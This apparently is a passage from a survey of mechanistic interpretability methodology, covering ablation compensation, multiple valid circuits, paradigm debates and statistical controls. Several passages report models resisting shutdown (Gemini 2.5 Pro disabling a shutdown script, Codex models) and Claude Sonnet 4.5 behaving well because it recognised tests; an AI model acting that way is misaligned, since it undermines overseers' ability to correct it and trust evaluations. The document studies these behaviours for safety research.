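| Experiment | Real network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
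|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches every row. This experiment was easy to choose because we already knew about the two routes. In a large network, where a second route may operate only in some contexts, researchers don't know in advance which experiment will reveal it.

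### When other parts compensate

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example, since they supply the name after researchers ablate the name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured how much each layer's own output added to the logit of the model's answer, and how far the logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer had added, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

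Some of the recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before. The rest came from later layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer but lowered it less this time. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so there must be another cause.

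Layers also counteract each other when nobody has ablated anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models (GPT-2 was an exception), each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew stronger as training went on.

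The size of the correction depends on the size of the previous layer's contribution, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the correction that follows it. The output will then change less than the layer's contribution suggests, even if no other component has taken over its function. Judging a layer by its contribution alone is also risky, since the next layer may partly cancel it.

Ablation is still useful. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so removing an important component still has some effect. They also took both measurements, which allows researchers to detect compensation.

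### Many circuits for one behaviour

In a large network, researchers can't check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough to search thoroughly. One of them had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

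- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The team tested every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each of these circuits that assigned every neuron a logical operation fitting its activity. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

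The problem was worse in larger networks. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The XOR network has only six hidden neurons, so many of its 85 circuits must overlap heavily. The team also counts two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. In addition, a network trained on a single trivial task has a lot of spare capacity. When the team trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to about four operations. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks, but they also have far more components, which could allow more explanations.

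Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unusual, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

They also ask whether an explanation must be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If people want an explanation only for prediction or control, any one that works may be enough. This holds only if the explanations agree about the cases people care about. In the two-route example, all three circuits predict the ordinary outputs, but someone relying on the circuit with A alone would wrongly expect the network to fail after A was removed.

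A stricter test can eliminate some of the candidates. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Many circuits matched the correct answers closely but missed most of the errors. On indirect object identification, one circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the errors. Restoring some omitted attention heads raised this to 75.1% on new examples and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Adding comparable random sets of heads helped less. The original circuit was therefore missing relevant heads, which a test based on correct answers alone couldn't detect.

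### A chip that people already understood

Researchers can also test their methods on a complicated system that they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the instructions it carries out. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were behaviours of an animal.

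Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that one of them is a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, that Donkey Kong happened to need and the other two games did not.

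The experimental result is correct, since the game doesn't start without that transistor. Only the label is wrong, and repeating the experiment wouldn't correct it. Attention heads named on the basis of a single task could be mislabeled in the same way.

Interpretability researchers are better placed than this comparison suggests. Jonas and Kording note that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Activation patching with two prompts that differ in one word comes closer to that simpler test. Wang and colleagues also tested their name mover heads outside the original sentences.

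Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods first on man-made systems whose workings are known. The tests on XOR networks and on Korznikov's artificial activations do this, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on a language model.

### Is there an overall error rate?

No survey gives an overall error rate for interpretability experiments. The available figures come from single projects and measure different things.

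*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports a screen of 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. At least 15 of them showed large effects that vanished under strict controls. One effect was positive in all 24 comparisons but didn't survive the controls in any of the six divisions of the data. Those 15 are about 11% of all the hypotheses tested. The share of promising results that turned out to be false would be more useful to know, and it could be much higher.

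*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a conclusion depends on the researcher's choices. Mahale searched for the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings, all fixed in advance and taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about how the model reaches its answer. Pairs of these combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time, and a typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined parts. Using the same scoring metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

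The most common claim came from 41.1% of the combinations. If at most one of the claims is right, at least 58.9% of the combinations gave a wrong one. That is a high rate for the field's most studied circuit, but it may not apply to careful researchers' work, because settings that are reasonable separately can be a poor choice together. Estimating a rate for the whole field would require repeating a random sample of published findings with suitable controls.

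## Does the field have a shared framework, and does it need one?

When two researchers find different circuits for the same behaviour, they can resolve the difference only if they agree on what counts as a component and a good test. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used the word paradigm for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described how scientific communities adopt and replace paradigms.

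A new field starts without a paradigm. Its researchers gather facts more or less at random, and reasonable people draw incompatible conclusions from them. Once most researchers accept the same paradigm, they stop arguing about foundations and use it to solve puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. Some results don't fit the paradigm, and he called these anomalies. If enough of them build up, the field enters a crisis, and researchers question its basic assumptions and try out rival paradigms. If one rival handles the anomalies better, researchers gradually move to it, and normal science starts again.

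Without the right concepts, people can misread even accurate measurements. Suppose someone who has never heard of entropy, a measure of disorder, builds a device that happens to measure it. The reading rises when a gas gets warmer, and also when two different gases mix. This person will conclude that the device responds to two unrelated things. Interpretability researchers likewise conclude that many neurons respond to unrelated things, and they may lack the concept that connects them.

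### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

Many researchers call the field pre-paradigmatic, Thomas Kuhn's term for a science that does not yet have a shared framework. In 2024 one of them assessed whether each of the field's leading ideas fits the evidence, applies widely, and gives later researchers something to build on.

The most successful idea was a mathematical description of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits," published by Anthropic researchers in 2021, shows how to split a model's computation into separate paths through its attention heads. The description follows from the network's design, so it applies to every kind of transformer. But it represents a model as a series of multiplications of very large tables of numbers, so researchers can learn little from it about whether a model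 has goals.

The assumption that features are directions did worse, because researchers can rarely use it to predict a result. If they look for a direction that represents some concept and don't find one, they can blame the data, the model or the concept, so the failure doesn't count against the assumption.

The remaining idea, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons. They can do this if most features rarely occur together. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but so would features that don't correspond to individual neurons. The apparent success of SAEs is also weak evidence for superposition, because an SAE may only be grouping similar inputs. For example, if animals differ in leg length and tail length, an SAE might find one feature per species and miss both lengths.

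*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older research programme that modelled the mind with simple networks. Both already held that networks represent things and that one representation can spread over many neurons. Interpretability researchers also ablate components of a network, much as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain by heating or cooling them. The standards for a publishable result are similar too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial one that responded to Donald Trump.

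Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two smaller ones, or waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that trained networks had any understandable structure, so it was enough to show that some did. The wave ended in a crisis over neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists had known about for years. The second wave began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks and others turned to SAEs to undo it. That wave has its own anomalies:

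| Anomaly | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Definition | Researchers treat features as the basic units of networks but can't say exactly what a feature is. |
| Several dimensions | Some features, such as days of the week, form a circle and don't fit on one direction. No general method finds where such features begin and end. |
| Arrangement | Features sit in particular positions relative to each other, and the theory doesn't explain why. |
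| Dictionary size | Small SAEs miss features, and the features in larger ones still break into parts. |
| Splitting and absorption | One feature becomes several in a larger dictionary, or a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. |
| Spread | It is unclear what it means for one feature to span several layers or heads, and the partial solutions conflict. |
| Use | SAEs help with some practical tasks and do poorly on others. |

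Sharkey dates the present crisis to early 2025, when a team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from using SAEs on practical tasks. A third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which Sharkey's own team works on. It splits up a network's weights instead of its activations:

weights = component 1 + component 2 + component 3 + ...

Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights, so the method looks for a set of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the output on texts that don't use that fact. Sharkey calls such components mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one. The method might also prevent splitting. An SAE's dictionary can grow without limit, but the components must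 add up to a fixed set of weights, which limits how finely anyone can divide them. Sharkey stresses that these are early ideas and that the methods of the time were not robust enough to show the ideas work in practice.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

In a comment on the post, the researcher Adam Shai replaced parameters with activations in Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition and found that it read almost as well. Shai concluded that the new method didn't look fundamentally different from the old one. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition was bound to resemble the second wave, because it was designed to solve that wave's problems, and that the post hadn't called it a new wave.

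Other readers objected to specific points. Sharkey had written that no mechanism can be missing if the components add up to the original weights, but researchers could explain many small components and still be left with a large one that they can't explain. A reader trained in neuroscience added that every experimental science raises or lowers something to see what happens, so the shared use of ablation is weak evidence of a shared paradigm. Another complained that Sharkey's history left out the older field of explainable AI, which had already run into many of the same failures.

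Sharkey concedes that the answer is partly subjective. The field has a paradigm if it is seen as a branch of neuroscience, but it may not have one as a branch of machine learning, because it is still trying to establish facts and practices that other researchers accept. Shai suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic just mean it has no good paradigm. The critic from 2024 said much the same and suggested saying "no good paradigm" instead. Sharkey isn't happy with the inherited paradigm either, so the two sides hardly disagree about the state of the field. Shai asked what researchers should do differently depending on the answer, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it made much difference.

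Some disagreement remains. Shai thinks researchers lack the right framework, and takes their modest progress, despite how easy it is to experiment on networks, as weak evidence for this. Sharkey thinks the next framework is at least as likely to be close to current ideas as to be far from them.

People can also use the label as a reason to avoid tests. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that while a field is still working out its goals, researchers need room to explore without benchmarks or fixed standards. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a comic song about interpretability methods, sympathises with this view but is wary of it. Potts started out in linguistics, where people joke that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, introduced in 1995, is still a program rather than a theory after 30 years of intense study.

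Potts thinks a field without benchmarks follows fashion. Famous groups get attention whatever they do, while an unknown researcher with a good idea has no way to show that it is good. For about ten months from May 2024, many people treated SAEs as the whole of interpretability, despite little experimental evidence for them. They dropped SAEs just as suddenly once insiders began to criticise them.

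Potts has a stake in this because he helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at steering. A later paper reported that SAEs can beat those baselines. Still, the benchmark gave both sides a common test, and the team built it in a few months on a small budget. Researchers can explore freely and still run comparisons like this.

### A science of an unusual kind

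Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which doesn't depend on whether its researchers share a theory. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they call it a "strange science". Its researchers observe, guess and test as biologists do, but they study mathematical objects that people made. Valid explanations must meet four conditions:

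- Model-level: they explain the output of the network itself, and not of a larger system that adds tools, prompts or other models.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that help people predict it.
- Causal-mechanistic: they trace the steps from input to output without gaps. Shark attacks may go up and down with ice cream sales, but they play no part in causing them.
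- Falsifiable: some possible result would show that they are wrong.

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification is this kind of explanation. A successful probe alone is not, because it doesn't trace causal steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer as well. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, so only the second kind of explanation shows how a network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation of this kind. Even if they are right, Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks show that experiments may not be able to identify it.

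The definition describes what interpretability researchers are looking for, but not how often they find it. A proposed circuit can consist of real attention heads, trace a complete path and be falsifiable, and still be wrong. The model-level condition also excludes much of what people now worry about, because a language model working as an agent uses tools and acts over many steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks might rely on alien concepts, which no person could understand even with good explanations and plenty of time. The field can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that this condition holds. They offer no argument that it is true, and invite others to prove or refute it.

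The philosophers Kästner and Crook make a more practical case in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Biologists break a function down into smaller functions (decomposition), find the parts that carry them out (localisation), and put the system back together to see whether it works (recomposition). No single method does all this, so researchers have to coordinate several and revise their hypotheses as results come in.

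Their main example is the work of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team found neurons that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back to the input through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To rule out the possibility that the curve neurons recognised only a limited set of curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the colour or filling. A member of the team then used the explanation of how edges combine into curves to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original neurons.

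This last step comes closer than most interpretability work to what Newell wanted from psychologists, an explanation that someone can run. It is also much stronger evidence than a patching score, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. But curve detection is an early and simple part of vision, and people had a clear idea of what a curve detector should do before anyone looked for one. That isn't true of most of what a language model does. Kästner and Crook show that interpretability can work like a life science, and they mainly argue that more of it should.

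### Should researchers aim for usefulness instead?

Some researchers think the field shouldn't worry about whether it is a science. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now tries to solve problems that matter for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It accepts that this work may no longer count as mechanistic interpretability.

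The team had found its progress disappointing. SAEs left persistent errors, and networks compensated for ablations. Models had also begun to work over many steps with tools, which made their behaviour harder to trace to a single computation. Newer models also behaved in ways more worth studying, such as noticing that they were being tested. The team thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, so it prefers work that will be useful soon.

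Its experience with SAEs also played a part. For much of 2024 the team judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations from a few features, but it didn't know what a better score meant. It learned more by testing a prediction. If SAE features are cleaner than raw activations, classifiers built on them should perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were, however, good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a person.

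The team therefore proposes to measure progress with proxy tasks. Researchers first choose a goal that matters for AGI, which the team calls a North Star, and then a task on today's models that gives evidence of progress towards it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. Researchers exploring out of curiosity should check after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, whether their insights help with any task. The team doesn't consider GPT-2 small a good place to explore, because its quirks may not carry over to leading models.

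The team's main example comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite the effort that had gone into them.

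Critics fear that a focus on usefulness will leave less room for discovery. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world and consider only plans that would work within ten years. The warning is fair, but we remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and most people who follow their curiosity for years discover nothing comparable. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but argues that too many already do.

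*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, describes a different danger. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals have extra overhead, yet must compete on the same tasks with people who only change the prompt. Work then survives because it performs better on those tasks, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

Another commenter thought the team was unintentionally following Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, researchers accept a paradigm because it solves a few problems they already consider urgent. If Kuhn is right, interpretability could get a good paradigm through practical success.

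### Did they give up too early?

Potts has mixed feelings about the change of course. The team spent about four years on complete reverse-engineering, which might be expected to take 40 or even 400. But if the purpose is safety, smaller and quicker wins make sense.

Potts also thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than anyone else in AI. Post-training, the work of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant, had comparable problems. Some reports attributed its supposed breakthroughs to contaminated data (models had already seen the test questions), while others found real gains. Post-training researchers kept making progress without declaring a crisis.

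The comparison with post-training is encouraging, but people who do post-training can see whether users get a better assistant, even if some benchmarks mislead them. Interpretability researchers who want to understand a model have no such check, so a false explanation can look as good as a true one for years.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more time wouldn't help. The paper treats language models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would take up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. Any short explanation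 must therefore leave things out, and these will tend to be the rare cases where safety failures happen.

Hendrycks also lists failures. In a 2021 study of BERT, for example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the team's explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the task. Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, a top-down approach that finds patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them.

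The argument about size works against a complete explanation of a whole model, but few people need one. A short explanation can cover one behaviour. For example, the team could describe the 50,000 weights of the curve detectors in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook similarly reply that researchers look for patterns that recur across a network, so they don't have to inspect every weight. Hendrycks's weather analogy also doesn't justify giving up the search for mechanisms. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they rely on causal laws about pressure, heat and moisture, which is a reason to look for mechanisms at a higher level.

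The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and Google DeepMind's team largely agrees with it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks as having some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on the long tail. The Sonnet 4.5 result also fits Hendrycks's view, since a direction in the activations did what more elaborate methods couldn't.

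Leo Gao, whose own research looks for simpler circuits, defends the goal that DeepMind abandoned. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that circuits have become simpler and more rigorously faithful. A reader commenting on the post objected that a model absorbs much of the detail of the world, more than one person can hold in mind. No one could then know everything about a model at once, but someone with enough time might still be able to work out the answer to any particular question, which would be enough for most purposes.

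### When is a useful tool not enough?

If people can check a result directly, they may not need an explanation. A Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they told the model that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, so they didn't have to look inside the network.

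The same fix worked less well on some of OpenAI's Codex models. Another research group found that these models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate about the reason, because it had no access to them. Unless researchers know why a fix worked on one model, its success is weak evidence that it will work on another.

A method can also do well on a proxy task but fail at the real goal. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that detects a lie only when the model openly thinks "I should lie now". If, say, models think this in 90% of the lies in a benchmark but only 10% of lies in real use, the detector will catch most lies in the benchmark and miss most of them in real use. Its developers could discover this with a more realistic test, if they had one, or by finding out what the detector responds to.

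Even the Sonnet 4.5 result has two possible explanations. Subtracting the direction may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the behaviour. The team considers this unlikely but says researchers should check. The 8% figure is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires finding out what the direction does.

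The gap between the two programmes is therefore narrower than their names suggest. DeepMind's team accepts any falsifiable prediction from an explanation as a proxy task, provided the explanation matters for safety. In one of its examples, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. A companion post from Google DeepMind includes a science of misalignment among the team's aims, so that researchers can establish why a model took a harmful action. This requires a causal explanation, even if not a complete one.

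The difference matters most for future models that behave well whenever their input looks like a test. Researchers can't measure how useful a tool is on such a model if they don't know how the model behaves on other inputs. They can try the tool on current models, or on models with problems they planted, but they need some reason to think the new model works the same way.

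## What would a mature experimental science of neural networks require?

Researchers need results that hold up when someone repeats the experiment or moves to the next model, whether they want a full account of a network or only a dependable tool. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments because researchers have full access to the finished network and know the exact rule by which training changed it. Simon and colleagues therefore consider complexity the main obstacle.

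Other sciences have remedies for many of the failures of small tests. When psychologists couldn't repeat many published results, they began to register their analyses in advance, use larger samples and correct for the number of tests. Some of these remedies carry over to networks almost unchanged. Others are easier to apply to networks than to people, because researchers can make a hundred copies of a network with random weights.

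### A hundred random networks

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy. To judge that figure, a researcher needs to know how well the same kind of probe would do if the network had learned nothing. A null model supplies the comparison: it is what one would expect to find if the claimed explanation were false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a test that works with most interpretability methods:

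1. Choose a score for the explanation. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new sentences. For a circuit, it could be how closely the circuit reproduces the network's output.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Make B copies of the network with the same design but new random weights.
4. Apply the whole method to each copy, including the training of any probe, and record the scores.
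5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

The result, p, is the share of networks that score at least as high as the trained one, counting the trained network itself. If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat it, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If the trained network is no different from the copies, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of copies, but using fewer copies raises the lowest possible p, which is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

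BERT's sentiment probes fail this test because they beat guessing but not the random copies, although the gap between the trained network and the copies did widen in later layers. The experiment on place names shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Before the first layer of Pythia-160m runs, a probe can already predict the locations of places about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. In the final layers, the trained model beats copies with random layers by about 25 standard deviations. Those copies kept the trained model's initial list of numbers for each word, so only the second figure measures what the layers themselves add.

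A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, since random layers preserve much of what is in the words. The useful measure is therefore how much the trained network adds to what the random copies provide.

Researchers can use null models other than a network with random weights. They can compare the network with a partly trained checkpoint to learn what the last stage of training added, or randomise a single block of layers to study that block. They should report which null model they used, because the choice changes what a low p-value means.

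The paper rightly calls this test "a very low bar". Almost any trained network differs from a random one in some way. A probe that passes has detected something that training produced, but it may not be what the researcher thinks it is.

### Counting the tests

Suppose a researcher tests each of the 131,072 features in an SAE to find those that respond to deception, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If none of the features is related to deception, about 131,072 × 0.05 = 6,554 will pass by chance. Some of these will probably look convincing to someone who reads the texts that activate them.

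The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 131,072, or about 3.8 in ten million. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but it misses many real effects of moderate strength.

A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further study can usually tolerate a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level, such as 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit:

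limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k / 131,072

The researcher then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that feature and all those before it. If 2,000 features pass, the limit for the last of them is about 0.00076, which is 2,000 times looser than Bonferroni's. About 100 of the 2,000 may be false. (The basic procedure assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain harmless ways. SAE features often overlap, so a researcher may need a stricter version.)

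These corrections are hard to use in practice with random networks. With 100 random copies, p can't fall below 0.0099, so no feature could meet the Bonferroni threshold. Meeting it would take more than 2.6 million copies. No feature would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure unless nearly 26,000 features each beat all 100 copies. It is also unclear what to compare each feature with, since feature 512 in one SAE has no counterpart in another.

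Researchers can get around this with a method from statistics. They train an SAE on each random copy and keep only the highest score that any of its features achieves. If a feature of the trained network beats the highest scores from all 100 copies, its p-value is about 0.01, already corrected for the size of the dictionary. A hundred copies are then enough, though researchers have to pay for training an SAE on each one.

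These corrections work only if the researcher counts every test, including tests of layers, prompts and scoring methods that produced no result. Registering the analysis in advance takes very little effort and makes the count easier to trust.

### Explanations with a margin of error

Pollsters report a margin of error, but interpretability researchers usually publish one circuit as though the data had left no room for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate. The researcher begins by specifying:

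- which questions the explanation should answer, such as what the network would output if a certain head were switched off;
- which kinds of explanation to consider, such as all sets of attention heads;
- how to measure the error when the explanation and the network give different answers.

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over the questions. People can reasonably choose different questions for different purposes, but once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best or whether several tie.

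The two-route network shows what an honest report would look like. Components A and B each copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output. A researcher might begin by giving equal probability to four circuits: A alone, B alone, both, and neither. Running the network on ordinary inputs rules out "neither" and leaves the others at one third each, however many inputs the researcher tries. When the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out B alone and leaves the other two circuits at one half each. Doing the same to B leaves only the circuit with both. A paper that reported "the circuit is A" after the first stage would have presented as certain a claim with a probability of one third.

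Researchers can't list every possible circuit in a language model, but they can approximate the margin of error by repeating the search on different samples of prompts. If one head appears in 97 of 100 searches and another in 40, readers can place more trust in the first. This measures only the variation due to the prompts. If the method always misses the second route, all 100 circuits will be wrong in the same way, so researchers should also vary the search settings, as Mahale did for indirect object identification.

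The effect of ablating a particular attention head on a particular set of prompts is a number that anyone can measure. The claim that the mechanism is located in that head needs much more hedging, because another path through the network may be able to perform the same computation.

Asking more questions about a network distinguishes between more explanations, but each question requires another intervention. Allowing more complicated explanations reduces the error, but then more of them fit equally well. People can keep track of only a handful of interacting parts, so the explanation with the lowest error may be too complicated for anyone to understand.

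Researchers should also compare an explanation with stronger alternatives than a random network. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the logit difference with 26 heads. To judge that result, we need to know how much other sets of 26 heads would keep, particularly sets that a sensible researcher might have proposed.

### From an observation to a mechanism

Statistics can show that an effect is real, but not that the researcher has described it correctly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the field with neuroscience and look for where both tend to draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. They propose five principles, P1 to P5, and a sixth, P0, that applies to all the others. A single finding can illustrate them. In GPT-2 small, patching one attention head moves the output from "John" towards "Mary".

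Every inference depends on how the researcher made the measurement. Zhang and Nanda detected one or all three of the main name-copying heads, depending on which words they changed in the prompt. Researchers should therefore try other counterfactual prompts and scores before interpreting a patching result.

P1 is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who patches a head can easily conclude that the mechanism is a head, because that was the unit patched. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. They would have missed this by looking only at single neurons. Hu and colleagues suggest checking the neighbouring levels, which for the name-copying head are a single direction within its output and the group of heads that includes its backups.

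P2 separates information that is present in a network from information the network uses. Scientists can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of these parts predicts how the person will categorise it. Similarly, a probe may find the repeated name in many places in GPT-2 small. To find out which places matter, a researcher has to change the information in one place and see whether later heads behave differently. Wang and colleagues did this when they replaced the signals from the S-inhibition heads and saw the name movers' attention shift.

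P3 separates whether a component matters from what it does. The head might copy whichever name it attends to, or it might favour any name that occurs only once. The researcher should write down what each possibility predicts, including what should stay the same. If the head copies, making it attend to "Anna" should raise the score of "Anna" even in a sentence that mentions Anna twice.

Interventions can exaggerate or understate a component's role. When scientists suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing exaggerated the region's role because it also disturbed other regions that depend on it. Ablating the name movers understates their role because the backup heads compensate for the loss.

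P4 separates what each part does from how the parts work together. When a mouse has to wait before it moves, neurons in both halves of its brain hold the plan. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half, and its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. They concluded that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher could similarly ablate the name movers alone, the backup heads alone, and then both groups together. If the joint ablation does much more damage than the two separate ones combined, the groups can substitute for each other.

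P5 is to look for what stays the same under other conditions, and then revisit the original choice of unit. If another copy of the model performs the same steps with different heads, the head was too specific a unit.

These principles are a sensible guide to how much a researcher can claim. After one patch, the researcher can say that the head affects the answer on these prompts, but can say that it copies names only after the tests under P3. But Hu and colleagues don't say how strong the evidence should be at each step, and they don't test whether studies that follow the principles reach more reliable conclusions.

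### What stays the same in another copy

Researchers already have some idea which findings will replicate. Tigges and colleagues' comparison of circuits suggested that an algorithm persists even when the components that carry it out change, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that it also stays fairly consistent across tasks. A claim about "heads that copy the name they attend to" is therefore more likely to replicate than a claim about the tenth head in the tenth layer.

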